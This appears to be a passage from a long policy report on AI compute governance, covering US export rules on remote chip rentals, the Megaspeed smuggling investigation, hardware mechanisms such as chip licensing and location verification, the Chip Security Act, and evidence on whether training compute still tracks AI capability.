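BIS claims in the rule's preamble that some rentals had been illegal since 2023. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the claim rests on the words "for an entity" in the October 2023 controls. BIS now says these words always covered exports on behalf of a Chinese company, including a company that would remotely use more than half of a data centre's compute. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

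BIS's position has some basis in the text, since an exporter that fills a data centre for one Chinese customer is arguably exporting the chips for that customer. But the position is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice about computing services and its support for a bill that would give it authority over remote access. Morrison Foerster calls the claims "contestable". A court might accept the new limits for future exports but decide that companies had no fair warning about older contracts. WilmerHale also doubts whether existing law authorises every part of the rule.

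### The Megaspeed investigation

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, shows why officials wanted to control both rentals and diversion. The company separated from the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road in 2023 and committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a *New York Times* investigation alleging that Megaspeed made chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China.

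The alleged smuggling of chips into China would have broken the export controls. According to Znews' retelling of the investigation, *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, serving Chinese customers remotely from Malaysia or Indonesia was not necessarily illegal, but it could have been if Megaspeed had imported the chips on a Chinese company's behalf.

In a joint statement in November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. Commerce had begun looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police. The Justice Department later took over the case.

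A *New York Times* report alleges that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed continued to receive large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after that. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia has also said it visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed says it follows all applicable laws.

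As of late November, no charges against Megaspeed appear to be public. Singaporean prosecutors have accused an associate of its former chief executive of making false statements to the server maker Super Micro about equipment's buyer and final destination. The charges do not name Megaspeed, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia*.

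Even if Megaspeed exported nothing to China, the case shows why checking only the buyer is not enough. Nvidia described the company as owned and run from outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. A seller who checked only the buyer's headquarters and owners would have approved the sale on that description. At about $30,000 per chip, $2 billion would buy some 67,000 chips, almost 90 times the number that now requires a licence. Some of the money would go to servers and networking, but Megaspeed would still exceed the new limit if it rented even a few per cent of that capacity to Chinese companies.

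### Cost, privacy and lost business

The rule also creates work for many data centres without large Chinese customers, because an operator can't know whether it is under the limit until it has checked who owns its customers and, in some cases, whom those customers serve. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need a reliable way of measuring TPP across all their customers, and some will have to renegotiate contracts that don't entitle them to this information. Large cloud providers already have compliance departments, so the work will probably be hardest for smaller ones.

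Most of the information concerns ownership and the amount of compute used, which is less sensitive than a customer's data or code. But some of it will go to chip sellers, who may have a commercial interest in knowing who rents from whom. The 2024 proposal raised a broader privacy problem, because providers would have collected identity details from all foreign customers, even those renting a single ordinary server. Egan and Heim's threshold would have avoided this by exempting small users.

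The risk to business depends on what customers can use instead. Chinese companies may turn to data centres with Chinese chips, although BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips could violate US rules. Nvidia can probably sell the affected chips to other customers while the shortage lasts. Operators in Southeast Asia that built data centres for Chinese companies have more to lose, because their buildings and power contracts can't move to another market.

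BIS also needs help from the governments of the countries where the chips are. It has threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said shortly before the rule came out that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Such records could reveal that a data centre has more chips than it declared, or that some have disappeared, but inspectors would still need the operator's own records to learn who was using the chips over the network.

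## Location checks and other controls built into chips

Malaysia's planned disclosures and the American rule on remote access both depend on what data centre operators tell a regulator. The chips could supply some of the same information through hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip or its firmware that report on or limit how people use the chip.

A mechanism against smuggling, such as Shavit's logs, has to withstand the chip's owner, who has plenty of time to take the machine apart, while the secure enclaves that Brundage and colleagues called for in 2020 mostly had to keep out hackers and cloud providers who might snoop on the data.

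*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) separates mechanisms that let outsiders see how developers build AI from those that enforce rules. A location check only provides information, whereas an off-switch enforces a rule. Much of the political argument since 2025 has been about whether accepting location checks would lead to off-switches.

### Operating licences and fixed sets

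Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers introduced the idea of "on-chip governance" in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). They thought export controls worked poorly on their own, because controls broad enough to be effective also hurt American companies.

One proposal was a chip that needs a current licence to operate. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, explained that a government or international regulator would renew the licences periodically and could stop a developer from training by refusing to renew them. Fist suggested that the same technique could block a model's release until it scored well enough on a safety test.

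Aarne, Fist and Withers expected the research and development to take between 18 months and four years. Replacing enough old chips with new ones would then take about four more years. If the work had begun when they published, the system would have been ready between mid-2029 and early 2032. To start the work, CNAS (2024) recommended a government working group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

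Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described two mechanisms in more detail in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). They asked whether chips with them could safely be exempt from export controls.

With **offline licensing**, a regulator signs a digital licence for one particular chip and a set amount of use. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works and stops when the licence runs out. The chip needs no network connection, so it can work in a secure facility. A smuggled chip would work only until its licence ran out. Short licences therefore give tighter control, but a failure of the regulator's computers could soon stop honest customers' chips too.

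With a **fixed set**, a chip exchanges data at full speed only with certain other chips and much more slowly with the rest. Connections within this small group stay fast, unlike under the data-transfer limit of 2022, so a company could still run a large model for its customers. A set of 256 H100s running at 30% of their theoretical speed would need about 42 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Fixed sets would be a weaker safeguard if developers found ways to train efficiently across slow connections.

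### A supervisor for every chip

Both RAND mechanisms enforce a rule that the designer chooses in advance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could enforce rules written later. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

One design adds a much smaller second processor, called a guarantee processor, and seals it in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a supervisor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The guarantee processor could count operations, limit the size of a training dataset, check a model's design or require a licence. It could also prove to an outsider that the chip had followed a rule without revealing the developer's work.

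*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) says the technology's most distinctive advantages are in international agreements, because it supports claims about a chip's future behaviour as well as its past. Shavit's logs would let inspectors discover a forbidden training run after it had begun, whereas a guarantee processor could refuse to carry it out. However, states would have to agree on who could update the rules, because that party would control the chips.

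Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considered both building the supervisor into new chips and adding it to existing designs, which would avoid waiting for a new generation of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. A firmware off-switch could use security hardware that chips already contain, but a sophisticated attacker might need to defeat only one component. The paper therefore proposes placing thousands of small security blocks throughout future chips, with each block separately checking that the chip has permission to run.

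| Mechanism | What exists already | What needs new engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Chips that check signatures on their firmware | A usage counter that the owner can't reset, and protection against physical tampering |
| Fixed sets | Fast connections that firmware helps to manage | A reliable way for chips to identify their partners and limit all other traffic |
| Flexible guarantees | Secure processors and tamper-detecting enclosures, used in banking equipment | A supervisor that keeps up with an AI chip, and an enclosure that lets its heat out |
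| Embedded off-switches | The security hardware needed for a firmware version | Thousands of security blocks in a new chip design |
| Location verification | Secret keys and remote attestation on recent Nvidia chips | Software and a network of trusted servers |

Location verification needs by far the least new engineering, which helps to explain why legislators started with it.

### How a chip can show where it is

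The usual method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version based on "landmark servers", which are trusted computers at known locations:

1. The server sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.
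4. The server measures the delay and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

No signal outruns light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most five milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is no more than

300 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

from the server. It is probably much closer. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, cables rarely run straight, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. If signing took four of the 10 milliseconds, the true limit would be 900 km. But a cheat might have a faster connection or a faster way to sign, so only the 1,500 km limit holds whatever the owner does.

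If the server is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't in mainland China, all of which is more than 1,500 km away. It doesn't show which country the chip is in, because the 1,500 km circle around the server includes Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Bangkok. The circle covers about 7 million square kilometres, almost three-quarters the size of China.

Replies to several servers narrow the area, since the chip must lie within every circle, but the method can't provide an address. To place a chip within 100 metres, a server would have to account for delays to within less than a millionth of a second, and ordinary network delays vary by far more than that. Fist likewise expected tracking at the level of a country, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. Even identifying the country is difficult near a border. For a data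 centre 150 km from China, with a server beside it, the reply would have to arrive within one millisecond to rule out China.

A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved. If the Singapore server waits 20 milliseconds for a reply, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, which includes Shenzhen, but it may be in Malaysia with a bad connection. A chip that doesn't reply at all could be in China, switched off, broken, or in a facility without an internet connection. A regulator has to decide how long a chip may go without replying before someone goes to look for it.

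The result also depends on the chip's secret key. A computer in Malaysia can't answer for a chip in Shanghai by forwarding the message, because forwarding takes time, but it could if someone had extracted and copied the chip's key. Even a genuine reply shows only where the chip is, so location checks address smuggling but not remote access.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology for tracking them. He planned a bill that would require location checks and prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

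Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May, and Foster and seven colleagues introduced a House version a week later. The bill kept the location checks but left out the start-up lock. The Senate text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or had been tampered with. Commerce could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and user, much like the one Sastry and colleagues had proposed.

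The Senate text also went beyond location. It would have required Commerce to study ways to check what work chips were doing and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. Commerce would then have had to require any methods it found appropriate, which could have included a way to disable such chips.

A July 2025 redraft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year and let exporters use on-site audits or, in some cases, certificates from American operators instead of timed signals. It also specified that the Act did not direct the department to require a kill switch or location hardware on the chip. An exporter could therefore comply by sending someone to count the chips, without using a hardware-enabled mechanism.

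That month, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports a 42–0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which made the bill seem more urgent.

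### The dispute over backdoors

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and asked whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, a hidden way to enter or control a computer system. The regulator cited American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and there appears to be no public evidence that the H20 had one.

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, responded a few days later with an argument aimed at both the US and Chinese governments. He wrote that chips should never contain backdoors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile states would eventually find them. He compared such features to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read users' messages and turned out to have security flaws. Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, such as features for finding a lost phone.

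The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that even mandatory location checks could create vulnerabilities in systems that use American chips, including those in allied countries. Trade associations said that the technology was untested and that companies should first validate it at a global scale.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replied that prototypes already worked on H100s and that nobody could validate a technology globally without deploying it. It added that chips already send their operators temperature and power data, so a location check would require little technical change.

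The security objection is strong against a remote off-switch, because an attacker who gained control of it could shut down data centres around the world, as could the government meant to control it. The objection is weaker against a timed reply, which gives nobody the power to stop the chip. Still, any added software can contain flaws, and a database of the world's AI chips would be valuable to spies. Legislators can reduce these risks by limiting the data collected to each chip's region and letting sensitive sites choose audits instead.

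Technical assurances are unlikely to satisfy China. Its regulators can't easily confirm that a chip's firmware does only what Nvidia claims, and an update could add functions later. Beijing's suspicion also had some basis in American proposals, whether or not it was right about the H20. Foster had proposed a start-up lock before he proposed location checks alone, and the Senate bill raised the possibility of changing how smuggled chips work.

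Supporters of the Act expect it to help exports. According to its text, better security could allow larger shipments to more countries with less paperwork, which was also the purpose of RAND's proposal. Exports will benefit only if the government relaxes its controls in return. If the government adds tracking and keeps every existing restriction, foreign customers get only the disadvantages of tracking and have another reason to consider Chinese chips.

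### Nvidia's own tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it was developing software roughly like what the bill called for. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers and relies on the chip's confidential computing functions. The software, later called Fleet Intelligence, was optional, but customers had a reason to install it because it also monitored the health of their chips.

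Nvidia then began to require some customers to use the software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region had to enrol in November 2026 to qualify for official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They must use the software to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits.

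TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. The trial is large, but it covers fewer chips than the median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites in person, though it has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

The software runs on the customer's servers, so it works best with honest customers. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers often use a shell company, which disappears once the chips have gone to China. Such a company would never install the software. Nvidia could notice that chips it had sold never appeared in the system only if it required every buyer to enrol and tracked resales.

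Nvidia's decision also weakens the claim that location checks are unworkable. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. In October the company maintained that the known diversion of chips was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, which, if true, would suggest that tracking is unnecessary rather than impossible.

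### The defence bill

Legislators like to attach other bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, because Congress passes one every year. By July 2026, senators planned to attach the Chip Security Act to their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. They also planned to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

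Support for the three bills grew in November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, the company under investigation for suspected smuggling. The board reinstated him 11 days later. The bills' sponsors cited the scrutiny of Nvidia when they urged Congress to keep the measures in the final defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, also promised to work to keep them in.

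On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include the three bills in the final package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the talks, who expected Congress to release the final text within days. As of early December, the Chip Security Act is therefore close to becoming law, but neither chamber appears to have passed the package.

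Eastland describes the planned requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad. This leaves the Commerce Department to decide whether timed signals, physical audits or both will be enough. Infobae reports that a September 2026 CSET study found timed signals to be the cheapest of these options. *MIT Technology Review*, whose reporting Infobae summarises, also considers them the hardest to evade.

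The Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them switch it off. Once a chip is in China, American agents can't collect it, so knowing its location is mainly useful for prosecuting sellers and refusing further shipments. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to check its operating licence before connecting. The bill would use the mechanism CNAS and RAND described in 2024, which would act as the kind of off-switch that Nvidia and the Chinese government both say they oppose.

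## Whether compute still tracks capability

Operating licences for chips, export bans and reporting thresholds can limit AI development only if the most capable models need a lot of compute. Researchers had good evidence for this when they began working on compute governance. Since then, developers have found several ways to get more capability from the same training compute.

### The original case

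*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from the history of AI that simpler methods using more compute have repeatedly beaten programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a problem. The program that defeated Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed a similar pattern twenty years later, as did speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton named learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with more compute. In search, a program works through many possibilities before it chooses one. This takes compute every time the program runs, so his argument applies to running programs as well as training them.

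*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that each tenfold increase in compute cut a model's loss by about 11%, across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Loss is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to more than 400 models:

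predicted loss = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

The loss is the sum of a minimum that applies to every model (*E*), a penalty that shrinks as the number of parameters (*N*) grows, and a penalty that shrinks as the number of training tokens (*D*) grows. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their data. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so the formula gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data.

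Using this formula and two other methods, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too large for its training compute, though the formula alone suggested seven times. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge, over seven percentage points more than Gopher. So even in the research that established the scaling laws, two models with equal training compute could differ noticeably in ability.

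Later work mostly supports the advice about dividing compute between model size and training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that other researchers have reproduced the result, and gives a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), this ratio barely changes with the compute budget because the two exponents are nearly equal. The formula predicts the loss itself less well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse the further they went beyond the compute of the models used to fit it.

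The formula also does not predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss, such as whether it can write working malware. Its recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but developers often have other goals. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, over 90 times the recommended ratio, which makes sense if the aim is a small model that is cheap to run.

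### Getting the same capability from less compute

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, which Anson Ho and others published in 2024, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* translates this into chips, estimating that a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.

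Other estimates range from similar to much higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold and a study of open models that found about threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the test scores of 179 models and got estimates higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall at several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the progress may come from better training data.

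The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold each year for models released between 2023 and 2025. The estimate is based on the models that needed the least training compute for their ability, and it includes gains from post-training. Some of those models may have learned from a larger model's outputs, or may use more compute at inference. In those cases some of the compute is still needed, but another developer or the user provides it.

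If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a tenfold fall takes log 10 ÷ log *r* years. For a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10<sup>25</sup> is enough | Time until 10<sup>23</sup> is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 years |

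Even the slow rates are awkward for fixed legal thresholds. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> set in October 2023 would have to fall to about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> by November 2026 at the threefold rate, or 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> at the sixfold rate, to cover the same capabilities. The lower threshold would cover Llama 3 8B, which people can run on a good laptop.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggest that small developers have benefited much less than these rates imply. They tried to trace the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study found for 2012 to 2023. When they removed individual improvements from a small model and retrained it, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that improvements they hadn't tested contributed less than another factor of ten.

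Much of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that, at 2023 compute levels, the transformer and the switch to Chinchilla's ratio together accounted for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

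This is a good answer to the fear that anyone with a home computer will soon catch up, but it extrapolates a long way from these experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. It also does little to ease concern about a company that trains just below a legal threshold, because 10<sup>25</sup> operations is easily enough to benefit from improvements that work best at scale.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

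*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The **access effect** is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The **performance effect** is that everyone, including the companies already ahead, gets better performance from the same budget.

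Suppose a leading company can afford 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, a small company can afford 10<sup>24</sup>, and some dangerous ability takes 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> with today's methods. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years the small company's budget will be equivalent to 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> of today's operations, which is enough to train a model with the dangerous ability. The leading company's budget will be equivalent to 9 × 10<sup>26</sup>, still a hundred times as much. If the leading company also increased its compute fivefold each year while the small company's budget stayed the same, it would have 2,500 times as much.

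The leader will therefore usually discover new abilities first, so a government that watches the leader gets some warning before those abilities spread. Pilz and colleagues concluded that overseeing the largest developers would address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

They also identified cases where a lead brings little benefit. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so extra compute stopped giving anyone much of an advantage. A better model may also fail to protect people where attack is easier than defence: even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. The performance effect is therefore a stronger argument for export controls than for policies meant to keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands.

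### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek produced the most famous example of the access effect when it released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To finish training in the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported, its H800s would have had to run at about a third of their theoretical speed at 16-bit precision. That is an ordinary rate, so the reported figure is plausible.

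In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it made by training V3's base model further with reinforcement learning. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips than expected, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

Much of the alarm concerned the $5.6 million cost of training V3, which DeepSeek had calculated by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said in its report that this figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of the hardware. At $30,000 each, the cluster's 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000, which excluded the cost of V3. People who compared these figures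 with an American company's whole budget exaggerated the difference, since final training runs are a small part of such budgets.

Critics of export controls took DeepSeek's V3 as evidence that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, replied in January 2025 that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was roughly in line with the usual yearly decline. He expected companies to spend any savings on training better models, so he thought access to chips would matter as much as before.

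The compute figures support Amodei's claim about the trend. V3 took about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which had come out 21 months earlier. If the two models were equally capable, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so the true rate was higher, but it doesn't look like a break with earlier progress.

V3 is weaker evidence about export controls, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. DeepSeek's comments a year later may be more informative. The company still blamed a shortage of training compute for gaps in its newest model's knowledge, so efficiency had not removed its need for chips.

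### From pre-training to reasoning

Until 2024, developers used nearly all of a language model's training compute for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Reasoning models get much of their ability from a later stage of reinforcement learning and from extra compute at inference.

The reinforcement-learning stage began small and grew quickly. R1's additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of V3's total. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek reported using more than 10% as much compute for this later training as for pre-training. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that the two stages had used similar amounts of compute.

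In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. Epoch's researchers thought OpenAI was getting more improvement from reinforcement learning than from a bigger model, and hadn't had time to scale up reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

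GPT-5 was nevertheless much more capable. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference of about a year's progress at the frontier. Even o1-mini, which OpenAI designed to be small and cheap, scores 2.16. If Epoch AI is right, a regulator who ranked GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training compute would have ranked the less capable model higher.

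This may have been temporary, because reinforcement learning started from a low base. When it takes 5% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten increases the total by less than half. Once the two stages are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute makes the total 5.5 times as large. Epoch's researchers therefore expected OpenAI's next generation to use more training compute again. No public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026 appear to show whether they were right.

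Extra compute at inference is a more lasting problem for rules based on training compute. A model like V3 needs about 7.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations for each token it generates. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens before answering, it needs 7.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>, which an H100 could in theory perform in seven and a half seconds, though it would take far longer in practice because memory speed limits inference. One user can easily get that much compute. A company that wanted to provide ten million such answers a day would need about 870 H100s at full theoretical speed, and many more in practice. Limits on chips can therefore restrict how widely people use reasoning models, but they do little to stop someone who needs only a few very good answers.

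*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, makes a similar distinction. If a model becomes dangerous only with a lot of inference compute, the user will need a large cluster, which inspectors may already be monitoring. If it needs only a little, governments would have to monitor far smaller clusters.

Reinforcement learning may also make training harder to detect. Separate groups of chips can generate a model's attempts at problems, so not all the chips need fast connections to each other. Much of this work also looks like inference from the outside.

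### Learning from a larger model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". DeepSeek tested this when it released R1, training several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had generated. One of these models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning and no teacher, and R1 itself solved 79.8%.

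The student got most of the way to its teacher's performance with very little extra compute. Distillation replaced a compute-intensive last stage of training, but the student had still needed a large amount of compute for pre-training. Alibaba reported using up to 18 trillion tokens to pre-train this generation of Qwen models. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that comes to about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3.

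Heim had discussed distillation in his 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, using the example of Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA that researchers had improved with the outputs of an OpenAI model. He thought the method would make it easier to come close to a stronger model but probably not to overtake it. If so, someone still needs a lot of compute to train each new stronger model, and distillation mainly shortens the time before others catch up.

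Distillation also gives companies a way around chip controls. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The companies would have benefited from the compute that trained Claude without importing or renting chips. An AI developer can look for such accounts and block them, but nobody can do this for a model whose weights are public.

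### How long the lever lasts

Hwang had warned in 2018 that hardware might not remain a good point of control, and in 2023 Heim tried to estimate how long it would remain one. Wiblin asked him when someone could train a model like GPT-4 for $100,000, a thousandth of its reported cost. Heim assumed that algorithms became twice as efficient every year and that a dollar bought twice as much computation every two years, and he estimated that it would take seven or eight years, until 2030 or 2031.

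Heim expected it to take longer in practice, because new algorithms might become harder to find, companies had stopped publishing them, and the memory on chips was growing more slowly than their speed. Wiblin replied that even ten years was not very long. Heim answered that compute governance "buys us a couple of more years", during which governments could prepare and the best-equipped developers could build defences. He was encouraged that frontier developers were doubling their training compute every six months, faster than efficiency was improving.

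Costs have since fallen faster than Heim assumed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and Heim guessed that the final training run had cost a little less than that, perhaps under half. V3 cost $5.6 million, also counting only the final run. If GPT-4's run cost $50 million to $100 million, the cost fell nine- to eighteenfold in 21 months. At that pace it would reach $100,000 between mid-2027 and early 2028, about three years sooner than Heim calculated. This estimate extrapolates from one company's figure, and part of the fall came from cheaper chip rental.

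Secrecy also protected the leaders less than Heim had hoped. DeepSeek published V3's design and weights, so someone who wants a model as good as GPT-4 no longer has to train one.

The leading AI companies, however, have kept increasing their compute. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, slightly faster than the rate Heim relied on. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $10.3 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2023 to $51.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025. It grew by more than 40% in the three quarters after DeepSeek released R1, which is evidence against the idea that efficiency had made chips less valuable. But these sales reflect what companies expect from compute, which may differ from what they get, and many of the chips will serve users instead of training models.

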